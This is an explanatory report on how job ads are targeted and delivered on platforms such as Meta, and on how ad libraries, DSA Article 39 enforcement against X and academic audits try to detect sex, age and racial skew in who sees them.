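# Transparency rules and audits for job advertising on online platforms

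## How a job ad reaches its audience and who can see the process

Employers now advertise many vacancies on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, 2023) cites a study, commissioned by Facebook in 2018, which found that one in four people in the United States had searched for or found a job through Facebook. Unlike a newspaper ad, which anyone who picks up a copy can see, an ad on a platform appears only to certain users. The employer first describes an audience, which is called targeting. The platform's software then picks which members of that audience will see the ad, which is called ad delivery.

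Either choice can keep people from seeing a job ad because of their sex, age or race, and they have no way to notice that they missed it. Transparency rules require platforms or employers to disclose something about how they made these choices. Auditors try to find out the same thing through testing or inspection, often without the platform's help.

### Buying the ad

A haulage firm that wants to hire drivers might advertise on Facebook, which Meta owns along with Instagram. The firm picks an objective, which is the result it wants, such as visits to its careers page. It supplies the creative (the ad's text, images and link) and sets the targeting, budget and duration.

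The ad's objective can change who sees it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, contrast reach and conversion objectives. With a reach objective, the platform tries to show the ad to as many of the targeted people as possible, while with a conversion objective it looks for people likely to act on the ad. If men click on driving jobs more often than women do, a conversion objective can shift the audience towards men even though the firm never mentioned sex.

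A firm can target a job ad by traits such as location and interests, or it can name the people it wants to reach. A custom audience is a list of named people that an advertiser uploads and the platform matches to accounts. LinkedIn calls this a matched audience and in 2021 accepted names or e-mail addresses; Facebook also took phone numbers, postcodes and other details. A firm might upload its past applicants to reach them again. Advertisers of ordinary products can also ask the platform to find users who resemble the people on a list, called a lookalike audience. Meta does not offer this for job ads in the United States, Canada or Europe.

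### The auction

None of this yet puts the ad in front of anybody. Whenever Meta has a chance to show a user an ad, it gathers the ads whose advertisers included that user in their audience and runs an auction among them. The highest bid does not always win. Instagram, in its help page on how its ads use machine learning, explains that the winner is the ad with the highest total value, a score that Nagaraj Rao and Korolova write as

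Total Value = Advertiser Bid × Estimated Action Rate + Ad Quality

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click through to the careers page. The model that makes this prediction is called a relevance estimator. Ad quality is a score that Meta's models compute from users' feedback, such as hiding the ad, and from features of the ad itself, such as sensational wording. Meta generally sets the bid too, through auto-bidding, in which the employer states a budget and Meta bids for each user on its behalf. Machine learning therefore generally sets every term in the formula. Meta does not give the advertiser any of the values, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

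This example applies the formula to invented numbers. The haulage firm has targeted men and women alike. Meta bids 2.00 on its behalf for each user, and the ad's quality score is 0.01. The relevance estimator puts the chance of a click at 3% for one man and 2% for one woman. In both auctions, the best rival ad, say for running shoes, has a total value of 0.06.

| | Job ad's total value | Rival ad | Who sees the job ad |
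|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2.00 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 | 0.06 | He does |
| Woman | 2.00 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.06 | She sees the shoes |

With that bid and that rival, the job ad needs a predicted click rate above 2.5% to be shown. A gap of one percentage point between two people's predicted rates therefore decides who sees the job when one rate is above that threshold and the other is below it. To show the woman the ad, Meta would have had to bid more than 2.50 for her.

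In practice the rivals vary from one auction to the next, so both men and women see the ad, but not equally often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best rival's total value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.03 and 0.09. The job ad then wins two auctions in three for men like this one and one in three for women like this one. If the audience is half men and half women, and both groups come up for auction equally often, men get two thirds of the showings.

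The prediction can reflect a person's sex without using a field marked "sex". According to Instagram, the models may consider a person's activity on and off Meta's services, and such activity can differ between men and women. But sex itself seems to be among the inputs. Berty Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organisation that complained about Meta's job ads in the Netherlands. In October 2026 she told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that it used data points such as age, interests, location and sex to determine who sees which ad (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). Her organisation was Meta's opponent, but she was describing a statement made at a hearing.

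Predictions also change while an ad runs, because the models take in new views, feedback and clicks. If the first women who see the ad for the driving job scroll past it, the estimate for other women may fall, and fewer of them will see it.

Platforms count both an ad's impressions, the number of times it appeared, and its reach, the number of different accounts that saw it. Six hundred impressions may mean that 600 people saw a job once or that 200 people saw it three times. An ad could have equal impressions among men and women and still reach three times as many men as women. This matters for any attempt to correct uneven delivery, including Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), which tries to even out impressions.

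### Where skew can enter

Delivery skew is a difference in make-up between the people who saw an ad and the people who could have seen it. In a wider sense, skew means that an ad's audience excludes or underrepresents a group, which can result from the targeting, the ad's content or the delivery.

Targeting is the most direct way to shape a job ad's audience. Employers used to tick boxes for sex and age, until journalists exposed the practice and Facebook settled lawsuits over it in 2019. Even without those boxes, an employer can target mostly men, perhaps unintentionally. For example, a haulage firm might target its ad using a list of its current drivers, nearly all of them men. Measuring delivery skew will not catch this, because the people who could have seen the ad were mostly men to begin with.

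An ad's creative can affect who applies in two ways. A picture of a man at the wheel may put women off applying, an effect that involves only the employer and the reader. The picture may also change who sees the ad. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann describe how a delivery algorithm may learn that an image gets a better response from one group and then show the ad preferentially to members of that group. The platform then turns the employer's choice of picture into something close to a targeting decision.

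Delivery can be skewed even when the employer has picked a balanced audience and a neutral picture, as the worked auction shows. Not all of that skew comes from the platform's predictions. More men may be online during the campaign, or other advertisers may be competing harder for women. In the invented example, the estimator could instead give both people 3%, with the rival ad worth 0.06 for the man and 0.08 for the woman. The job ad would then score 0.07 in both auctions and still reach only the man. The effect on the woman is the same whatever the cause, but anyone trying to show that the platform's model is at fault has to rule out such explanations, and this is much of the work of auditing.

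### The special ad category

Meta's main restriction on job advertisers is the special ad category, a label that advertisers must attach to ads for housing, employment or financial products, and that limits their targeting options. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, sets out the rules. Employers cannot choose a sex, and the age range is fixed at 18 to 65 and over. A chosen place must include at least the surrounding 15 miles (25 kilometres) in the United States and Canada, or 15 kilometres in Europe, and employers cannot select postcodes or exclude areas. Meta limits location targeting because a neighbourhood can be a proxy for race or class. Employers also cannot target by behaviour or demographic traits or use lookalike audiences, and they must choose interests from an approved list.

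The same page lists including and excluding custom audiences among the features the category still supports, although Meta offers a check on whether a given customer list is eligible for such campaigns.

The rules took effect in the United States in December 2019, in Canada in December 2020 and in Europe in December 2021. They now apply to any advertiser that is based in the United States or whose ads reach the United States, Canada or Europe. It is not quite clear which parts of Europe are covered, because Meta's advertising policy, *Discriminatory Practices*, refers only to "certain parts of Europe". A business based outside the United States whose ads run only outside these regions must still fill in the field but may enter "none" and keep the full range of targeting. A Brazilian or Indian firm can therefore advertise a job at home with settings that Meta would reject for an ad in Ohio.

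Enforcement starts with advertisers labeling their job ads. Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to find job ads that lack the label, and may pause them. Other platforms' rules are less strict or apply in different countries. Google's *Employment in personalized advertising* covers only the United States and Canada. As Nagaraj Rao and Korolova described it in 2023, LinkedIn still let employers target by age and sex, but asked them to certify that they would not use the platform to discriminate.

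All these limits apply to the employer. They do not stop the platform from using sex or age to predict who will click, so an employer can select "all genders" and the ad can still be shown to an audience of men.

### When skew is unlawful

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers, employment agencies and unions to publish a job ad "indicating any preference, limitation, specification, or discrimination" based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (*Other unlawful employment practices*, 2023). An ad may express a preference if sex, religion or national origin is a bona fide occupational qualification, meaning a genuine requirement of the job, but no such exception exists for race or colour. The *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) publishes, has a matching ban for age and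 protects people aged 40 and over. In 2019 the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces both laws, found reasonable cause to believe that seven companies had broken them with Facebook ads whose wording and settings limited the audience to men or younger people (Teachout, 2019, *EEOC Says Facebook Job Ads by Seven Companies Discriminated by Sex and Age*).

These bans fit an employer who selects "men" as an ad's audience much better than a platform whose model chooses who sees it. The Title VII section does not mention ad platforms, and Imana, Korolova and Heidemann thought it unclear whether the law applies to them. A platform can also attribute the skew to qualifications, which the law lets an advertiser consider, and it can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what others publish on them. That protection looks weaker where the platform's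 own algorithm causes all of the skew, which is why auditors work so hard to isolate the algorithm's effect.

In European Union law, *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers sex discrimination, *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers discrimination based on age, disability, religion or belief and sexual orientation, and a separate directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin. Member states must write these rules into national law. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on one of these grounds. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The first two directives apply to recruitment conditions and count an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. Member states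 may allow more exceptions for age, such as a maximum recruitment age for posts that need long training.

An employer who restricts a job ad to men discriminates directly. A system that shows each ad to the people most likely to click may well count as discriminating indirectly, since its criterion looks neutral but its results may not be. The next question is whether relevance to users and cheap clicks for advertisers are good enough reasons when the ad is for a job, and whether the platform could have achieved them with less harm. If the system uses sex to predict clicks, it is also open to dispute whether the criterion is neutral.

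### Who can see what

Applying these rules takes evidence, and access to it is very uneven. Instagram users who receive an ad can open "Why you're seeing this ad" for details of whom the advertiser wanted to reach, but there is no similar feature for ads they weren't shown. Employers get a report on their own campaigns, but the detail depends on the platform. In 2021 Facebook broke results down by location, age and gender, while LinkedIn gave location, job title, industry and company, so an employer couldn't use LinkedIn's report to check whether its ad was skewed by sex.

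Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, last updated in December 2023, links to some thirty "system cards" that explain ranking in products from the Facebook feed to its dating service, but none covers ad delivery. An outside firm reviewed Meta's compliance with its 2022 settlement over housing ads. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Even this reviewer worked from totals that Meta supplied every four months, with no access to internal data and no information on costs.

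| Who | What they can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Job seeker | Ads that arrive, with a short account of the intended audience | Every job ad that did not arrive |
| Employer | Its own targeting, spending, impressions, reach and clicks; on Facebook also age and sex of the audience | Bids, estimated action rates and quality scores; other employers' results |
| Public | The content of running ads, through the platform's ad library | For job ads on Facebook in 2023, the targeting, the budget and everything about who saw them; EU law now requires more |
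| Outside researcher | What the public sees, plus an advertiser's report on any test ads the researcher buys | The algorithm, its inputs and the delivery of real employers' ads |
| Regulator | What a law, an investigation or a settlement obliges the platform to hand over | Whatever lies outside that duty, and often the means to check the figures |
| Platform | Targeting, bids, predictions and delivery for every ad; the sex and age that users state | Users' race, which Meta estimates from surname and postcode for VRS |

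## Public ad libraries and what they reveal about job ads

A job seeker who was never shown an ad can look for it in the platform's ad library, a public register of the ads the platform runs. The information available there depends mostly on where the ad ran. Meta decides what to publish about job ads in the United States, while EU law sets a minimum for ads in the European Union, and Meta publishes slightly more than the law requires.

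### One ad in Ohio and in Italy

Suppose the haulage firm from the earlier example advertises driving jobs in Ohio. A visitor to Meta's library chooses a country and then a category, such as employment. When Nagaraj Rao and Korolova used the library in January 2023, the entry for such an ad contained its text, its pictures or video, the link, an identification number and the date the ad began. Meta did not publish the ad's targeting, its budget, the number of people it reached, or their sex or age. It published those details only for political ads. The entry disappeared once the firm stopped the ad, because Meta kept only active job ads in the library.

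Collecting the ads was laborious too. The results page stops loading after a few hundred ads, so the two researchers studying the pictures in job ads split each search into 26 (for example, "truck driver a" to "truck driver z"). They then ran a separate search for every employer they found.

Meta does not seem to have changed much for American job ads since then. In 2026 Apify's *Facebook & Meta Ad Library Scraper*, a sales page for a tool that copies library entries, offered reach and breakdowns by age and sex for ads in the EU, the United Kingdom and Brazil, but did not mention the United States. This is weak evidence, but a seller would have good reason to advertise American figures if it could collect them.

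Claims Journal reported that a group of women truckers used ad library data in a US complaint against Meta, and that the data showed some job ads going to audiences that were more than 99% male. If Meta published delivery figures only for political ads, those job ads presumably ran under the political label.

If the firm runs the same ad in Italy, Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, applies. It covers all ads, not only political ones, on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Job boards with fewer users are exempt. According to the text in *Art. 39 DSA*, an online edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman, each platform must offer a "searchable and reliable tool" that accepts several search criteria at once, and an application programming interface (API) that lets researchers' software fetch entries in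 bulk. The platform must keep each entry until a year after it last showed the ad, and may not include personal data about the people who saw it or could have seen it.

Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, lists the fields that the article requires. They go well beyond what Meta published in the United States.

| | Job ad in the US (Meta, 2023) | Minimum under Article 39 | Job ad in the EU (Meta, 2026) |
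|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, pictures, link | Content, product and subject matter | Text, pictures, link |
| Advertiser | Its Facebook page | Who benefits and who paid | Both, as the advertiser declares them |
| Dates | Start | Whole period | Whole period |
| Ended ads | Removed | Kept for one year | Kept for one year, with gaps |
| Targeting | None | Main parameters, including exclusions | Age, sex and location |
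| Reach | None | Total, and by member state for targeted groups | Exact total, by country, age and sex |
| Spending, impressions, clicks | None | Not required | None |

The law does not require ad libraries to show the sex and age of the people an ad reached. Meta adds this breakdown, and without it an entry could not be used to detect skew by sex. Under the current law, Meta seems free to remove the breakdown.

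### Reading an entry

SearchApi's *Meta Ad Library Ad Details API Documentation* includes a sample entry for an ad that ran in Italy. SearchApi, which sells software for reading the library, does not identify the advertised product, so the ad can stand in here for the haulage firm's.

The first lines give the location as Italy, the sex as "All" and the ages as 18 to 65. They describe the advertiser's targeting, but they are almost uninformative on a job ad. The special ad category fixes both sex and age in Europe, so these values are the same on every correctly labelled job ad. Employers can still choose custom audiences and approved interests, but Meta leaves these choices out of the library. If the firm had aimed its ad at its list of current drivers, the entry would still give the sex as "All". *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) compared the public repositories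 of Meta, Google and X with the explanations that users in Germany received alongside their ads, and found that Meta's repository disclosed only demographic and location targeting.

The entry next lists the ad's reach within the EU as 1,613. Meta's developer page *Age Country Gender Reach Breakdown* gives the unit as the "Accounts Center account", so the figure is the number of accounts the ad reached. The entry leaves out impressions, which a reader would need to check Meta's Variance Reduction System.

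The last part divides those accounts by country, age and sex. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,210 belonged to men and 403 to women, so that 75% of the people reached were men. Several different causes would produce the same entry. The firm may have uploaded a list that was 75% male, in which case Meta delivered the ad evenly and the skew came from targeting. The firm may instead have targeted all Italian adults, and Meta's relevance estimator favoured men. Rival bids, or who was online that week, could also have caused the skew.

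A reader would need to know the make-up of the eligible audience to choose between these explanations. Imana and colleagues describe Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department as defining this audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has received at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past thirty days. If half of that audience were women, the invented ad's share of women would be 25 percentage points below the baseline. If a quarter were women, it would match the baseline exactly. The sex ratio of all Meta's users in Italy could serve as a substitute only if the employer used no list or interests to target the ad, and Meta omits that information. Even a correct baseline would not show the effect of competition from other advertisers.

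Race does not appear at all, so an EU entry offers no way to look for racial skew.

### Measuring skew from library data

No published study appears to have used the EU entries to measure skew in job ads. The nearest equivalent is *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026), which drew on Meta's library for the 2024 European Parliament elections. According to a summary from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, the study covered more than 110,000 ads in 25 EU countries, with over 7 billion impressions. The male share of the audience for populist parties' ads was on average 6 percentage points higher, after the researchers allowed for the ads' content, competition on the platform and targeting.

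The study could only partly account for targeting. The researchers used a separate Meta dataset to find the age and sex each party had selected, but they could not get interests, behaviours, job titles or locations. A party that targeted people interested in motor racing would have had a mostly male audience before Meta's algorithm had any effect, so choices like that may explain some of the 6 points. A study of job ads would have the same gap, and would also lack the spending and impression figures given for political ads. It could still compare one employer's ads for different jobs, such as driver and nurse, in the same country and week. A consistent difference between their audiences would be a good reason to test Meta's delivery directly.

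Other researchers have been less careful to distinguish targeting from delivery. *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs* (2024) examined American climate ads. The ad library gave the make-up of each ad's audience but not the advertiser's targeting choices. The researchers counted an ad as targeted at men if only men had seen it (47 ads) and as targeted at women if only women had (59 ads). Some of those advertisers may have chosen a mixed audience, and the algorithm may have shown their ads to only one sex.

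Benzaamia and colleagues found that Meta, Google and X attribute every targeting parameter in their ad repositories to the advertiser, even though the researchers' own experiments showed that the platforms' optimisation had introduced some of them. People using the repositories could therefore blame an employer for a choice it never made and miss the platform's part in skewing who saw the job ad.

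### Google, TikTok and LinkedIn

*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), from the Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT), is the most recent comparison of platforms. It scores the ad libraries of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat, as they stood in April 2026, on 13 criteria taken from Article 39. None complied fully, and Meta came closest.

| | Search | Targeting shown | Reach shown |
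|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | By words in the ad or by advertiser, with filters | Age, sex, location | Exact, by location, age and sex |
| TikTok | By words or advertiser, but obvious words often fail | Age, sex and country; occasionally interests, audience lists and past interactions | Broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Google | By advertiser's name or web address only | Whether the advertiser used demographics, location or context | Broad ranges, one country at a time |

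Google's gaps are the most serious for job ads. Its limits on job-ad targeting do not apply in Europe, so its own rules may allow an employer in Germany to target a job ad at men. Google's ad library would disclose that the employer used some demographic criterion, but not whether it was sex or age. Researchers also need to know the employer's name, because they cannot search the library's ads by a word such as "driver".

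TikTok's ad library discloses the sex and age the advertiser selected but omits the ad's caption and outgoing link, where a viewer would normally find the vacancy. It reports reach in ranges too wide for comparing groups.

LinkedIn has been on the European Commission's list of very large platforms since 2023 and must also keep an ad repository. Neither ÖIAT nor Benzaamia and colleagues tested it, although LinkedIn is the platform most closely tied to recruitment. Article 39 requires LinkedIn to disclose any targeting by age or sex in the EU, so its repository should show when an ad was aimed at men under 35. But LinkedIn does not have to publish the sex of the people an untargeted ad reached.

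### How much is missing

An ad library is useful for finding discriminatory ads only if it includes them. ÖIAT tested this by noting ads in the platforms' feeds and then searching for them in the libraries. It could not find most of the Snapchat ads. Meta's search worked better, but ads sometimes disappeared from the library, and searching for phrases copied from an ad did not always find it. ÖIAT also cites Reuters reports suggesting that Meta removed fraudulent ads from the library so that outside checks would find fewer of them. Those reports concern scams, not job ads, but they show why someone other than the platform should check whether the library is complete.

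The best-documented failure is at X, formerly Twitter. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes a French test in which a researcher drew 250 ads at random from those that 151 users in France had seen between September 2023 and April 2024. X's repository contained 58% of them, largely because X dropped ads from suspended or deleted accounts. X called the sample very limited, but if the 250 ads are treated as independent draws, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the share is still far below 100%. X's stronger objection was that all the users were French and the test covered the first months of the new law.

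The timing of a test also matters. In an earlier exercise, the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst looked up ten ads a day after one user had seen them, and X cited the result as proof of accuracy. The Commission replied that gaps may appear later. In May 2024, its staff retrieved a list of more than 260 ads by one advertiser in Germany. Five weeks later, the same request returned an empty file, although some of the ads were less than a year old. A job seeker who learns of a vacancy months later would have the same problem.

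### The case against X

X's search tool required users to specify one member state, one advertiser and a time period, so nobody could search for driving jobs or for ads that excluded women. Each report took three minutes and twenty seconds because the tool made the user's browser check 100 times, at two-second intervals, whether the file was ready. When Commission staff sent the 100 checks in quick succession, the file arrived within seconds. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova found 446 employers advertising for truck drivers in the United States. At X's speed, checking that many employers one after another would take almost 25 hours for each member state.

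The file gave a link to each ad instead of its content, so the link stopped working if the employer deleted the post. The API returned an error message even to users who paid $100 a month.

X replied that the Commission had never issued guidance on what "searchable" meant, and that the independent auditors it had hired had found its repository compliant. The Commission nevertheless found that X had breached Article 39 for at least 27 months. It fined X €120 million in total, with €35 million for the repository and the rest for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

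In the preliminary findings that led to this decision, the Commission considered that users must be able to search by every type of information listed in Article 39. Google and Snapchat do not allow that either. But as of April 2026, ÖIAT had found no Commission findings against either company under Article 39, or against Meta.

The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026, according to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). Fabbri points out that most of the evidence came from tests that outsiders could repeat. Anyone with a browser and enough time could therefore build a similar case against another platform.

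In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan, which promises better search, faster reports, more information about each ad and a working API. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an outside audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that the Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, chiefly because of its audit measures. Meanwhile, X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in that case.

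TikTok avoided a fine by making commitments, which the Commission accepted on the same day that it fined X. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*, TikTok will show each ad in full, including its links, update the library within 24 hours, and publish targeting criteria along with the sex, age group and country of the people reached. Article 39 does not explicitly require this breakdown of the people reached, and Meta provides it by choice. The commitments bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026). In April 2026 ÖIAT found that TikTok had not yet carried out any of the commitments, although the deadlines ranged from two to twelve months.

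### Proposals for job ads

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova want Meta to publish at least as much about job ads as about political ads. This would include the targeting, budget and audience make-up of each past and current ad, and a full list of employers who advertise. They also want Meta to label each ad with its industry, make the pictures easy to download, and report the demographics of the people who responded to the ad as well as of those who saw it, none of which it does for political ads. They ask for all this data for each campaign over its whole run, because the weekly or advertiser-level totals that Meta provides for political targeting can hide one skewed ad among many balanced ones.

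The EU entries already include some items on this list, such as past ads and reach by age and sex, but not budget, responses or the industry label. Article 39 does require the "subject matter" of each ad, which for a job ad arguably means the occupation. The Commission's objection to X supports that reading, because the Commission held that researchers cannot work out the subject of thousands of ads from links to pictures and videos.

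Data on responses would need careful interpretation. If 3% of the men and 3% of the women who saw a driving job clicked on it, that would not show that men and women in general were equally interested, because the platform had picked out the women it predicted were most likely to click.

The demand for parity with political ads is also harder to apply in Europe now, because Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in October 2025. The rules for political ads are still a useful comparison on how long ads must be kept. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the planned EU repository must keep each political ad for seven years after its last showing, compared with one year for a job ad under Article 39.

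*A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency*, published in 2021 by Laura Edelson and four co-authors, went further and called for disclosure of all digital ads. Disclosure by category depends on correct labels, and Benzaamia and colleagues cite earlier work by Edelson and others which found that advertisers could easily avoid having their ads classed as political. An employer can keep its ads out of a jobs-only register in the same way, by leaving off the employment label. Article 39 covers all kinds of ads, but only on the largest platforms.

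None of these fields would show the eligible audience or the platform's predictions, so Nagaraj Rao and Korolova also ask Meta either to stop optimising the delivery of job ads or to let researchers query the models used to optimise it.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Publishing totals by age and sex reveals little about any individual when an ad has reached 1,613 accounts. It may reveal more when a small employer advertises in one valley and the table shows only one woman over 55. The risk grows if the platform also reports who clicked, since her current employer might guess that she is looking for another job. Platforms could merge small groups or add random noise to the counts. The broad ranges that TikTok and Google publish also protect people, but they hide skew, since two ads that each reached "1,000 to 10,000" people may differ tenfold.

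Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing an ad's reach than to publishing its spending. A rival could not reconstruct Meta's estimator from knowing that 75% of an ad's audience was male. Employers also have a weak case for keeping secret whether they selected an audience by sex or age, because anti-discrimination law forbids that choice for most jobs. Budgets and responses are more sensitive, because together they would let a competitor work out what each applicant cost. Publishing budgets in bands would weaken that objection while still letting researchers compare ads with similar budgets.

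X argued that it would have to rebuild its systems to produce reports faster, at great expense and with no guarantee of success. The Commission's quick test undermined that claim, at least on the waiting time. Meta would have an even weaker argument about cost in the United States, because it already compiles the targeting and the reach by age and sex for ads in the EU. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova consider their proposals feasible because Meta has already built, for political ads, most of what the proposals require.

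## What the pictures in job ads show about employers' choices

Meta's ad library shows the pictures in running job ads in both Ohio and Italy, so anyone can check which pictures an employer chose, even where Meta doesn't publish the targeting. A haulage firm in Ohio can no longer select "men" as its audience on Facebook, but it can still fill its ads with pictures of male drivers.

Pictures of people in job ads can affect both who applies and who sees the ads. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova draw on research suggesting that job seekers study the people on a recruitment page for clues about who belongs there, and that applicants tend to resemble the people pictured. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested how implied identity, the sex, age or race that a picture suggests, affects who sees an ad on Facebook.

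### How Facebook responded to faces

The researchers bought ads that differed only in the face they showed. They launched each batch at the same time, from one account, with the same text, budget and audience. Rival bids and people's time online therefore affected every ad alike, so a consistent difference between ads suggested that the algorithm was responding to the picture.

Facebook reports only the age, sex and location of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers inferred race from location. They took names and addresses from the voter records of Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race, and uploaded them as custom audiences. One audience combined White voters from Florida with Black voters from North Carolina, and the other reversed the states. Every ad ran once to each audience. If Facebook reported that someone in Florida had seen the copy shown to the first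 audience, that person was almost certainly White. Adding the results for the two copies together cancelled out differences between the states.

The first batch used 100 stock photographs, half of Black people and half of White people, to advertise a university's careers guide. The audience was 73.8% Black for the pictures of Black people and 56.3% Black for the pictures of White people. Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and background, so the researchers generated portraits with StyleGAN 2, a neural network that produces realistic faces of people who do not exist. This let them change a person's race and keep nearly everything else the same. In the generated portraits, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points, close to the 25 points they had measured with stock photographs in the same age group.

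The researchers then ran job ads for 11 occupations, from logger to nurse. For each, they pasted a generated face onto a stock picture of the workplace and linked the ad to real vacancies on the job site Indeed. Each ad had four versions, showing a Black man, a White man, a Black woman or a White woman. They labelled them all as employment ads, so Meta's targeting restrictions applied. The ad for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 55% Black when it showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a White man.

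Across the 11 jobs, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 10.5 percentage points on average. The average was 14.1 points for pictures of women and 7.0 for pictures of men. The 27-point gap for lumber was extreme, at nearly four times the average for men.

Facebook showed some job ads to a higher share of women than others, but changing the pictured face from a man's to a woman's had no significant or consistent effect on that share. This weakens the argument that trucking firms make Facebook show their jobs to fewer women by picturing only men, though such pictures may still discourage the women who see them. Results for the careers guide ads were mixed. Among users aged 45 or under, a woman's face raised the share of women who saw the ad by 8 percentage points with stock photographs and 14 with generated ones. When the ads could go to all ages, it made no significant difference,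 partly because Facebook showed many of the pictures of young women to men over 55.

The tests date from spring 2022. Meta has since extended its Variance Reduction System to job ads in the United States, which may have reduced the effect. But the system only changes who sees an ad, so it would not help a woman who sees the ad and concludes that the firm wants men.

### Counting the people in job ads

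To find out how common one-sex pictures are, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova collected ads for truck drivers and nurses, since in the United States 91.9% of truck drivers are men and 87.9% of nurses are women. They added a letter of the alphabet to each search, but some searches, such as "truck driver a" and "truck driver k", still returned too many ads to load, so they added a second letter to those. They ended up with 446 trucking advertisers and 360 nursing advertisers, which had used 4,322 distinct pictures in total.

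Two annotators recorded whether each picture showed workers and what sex they appeared to be, ignoring bystanders such as a nurse's young patients. The researchers dropped 105 advertisers because the annotators disagreed about their pictures or could not tell, for instance when a face was blurred. Many of the remaining trucking ads showed only trucks. That left 159 trucking and 259 nursing advertisers that showed people. Of the trucking advertisers, 57% showed only men, and of the nursing advertisers, 42% showed only women. Just five trucking advertisers showed only women, and four nursing advertisers showed only men.

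One-sex campaigns became less common as advertisers used more pictures.

| Distinct pictures used | Trucking advertisers showing only men | Nursing advertisers showing only women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 33 (76%) | 45 of 64 (70%) |
| 2–5 | 42 of 59 (71%) | 48 of 107 (45%) |
| 6–9 | 13 of 28 (46%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| 10–14 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 15 or more | 4 of 29 (14%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
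| All | 90 of 159 (57%) | 108 of 259 (42%) |

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova treat a large number of distinct pictures as a sign that the advertiser put thought into them. They looked more closely at the 22 trucking and 18 nursing advertisers that used at least 15 pictures, including at least five of people. Of these advertisers' pictures of people, 83% of the trucking ones showed men and 71% of the nursing ones showed women.

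Chance could account for much of the fall in the table. If every trucking advertiser drew its pictures at random from a stock in which 83% showed only men, 83% of advertisers with one picture of people would show only men, compared with 39% of those with five and 16% of those with ten. The advertisers with many pictures need not have been more careful. A single picture of one man is therefore almost no evidence of what an employer wanted, but HireMaster's eight distinct pictures of people, all showing men, are harder to attribute to chance.

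Several of the busiest trucking advertisers were recruitment sites such as Findatruckerjob.com, not haulage firms, so the employer did not always choose the pictures. The library also omits the budget and reach of each American job ad, so an advertiser with a balanced set of pictures may have spent nearly all its money on one picture.

### Fifteen employers and a job site

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova compared the race as well as the sex of people in 15 advertisers' pictures from late 2021 with government figures for the matching occupations. The advertisers included Uber, Best Buy and the New York police. Women's share of the people pictured was higher than their share of the occupation for ten advertisers and lower for four. Black people's share was higher for eight and lower for one. White people's share was higher for none and lower for twelve. The remaining comparisons were inconclusive.

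Some employers' ads showed large gaps between the people pictured and the workforce in that field. Women made up 55% of the people in ads for the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, compared with 24% of workers in protective services. HopSkipDrive, which recruits drivers to take children to school, showed no Black people in its ads, although 22% of school bus drivers are Black.

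The margins of error are too narrow, though, because the researchers counted every use of a picture as a new observation. Best Buy's 147 observations were three pictures used repeatedly. The racial comparison is also flawed, because the annotators had to choose between "White" and "Hispanic", whereas the government statistics count Hispanic people under whichever race they report, which for many is White. That mismatch probably explains some of the apparent shortage of White people.

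The researchers could follow only the job site Monster over time, because the other advertisers had too few ads left a year later. Monster's pictures changed markedly between 2021 and 2022.

| Job advertised by Monster | Women, 2021 and 2022 | White people, 2021 and 2022 | Black people, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 45%, then 66% | 28%, then 44% | 48%, then 42% |
| Security officer | 49%, then 66% | 33%, then 45% | 50%, then 42% |
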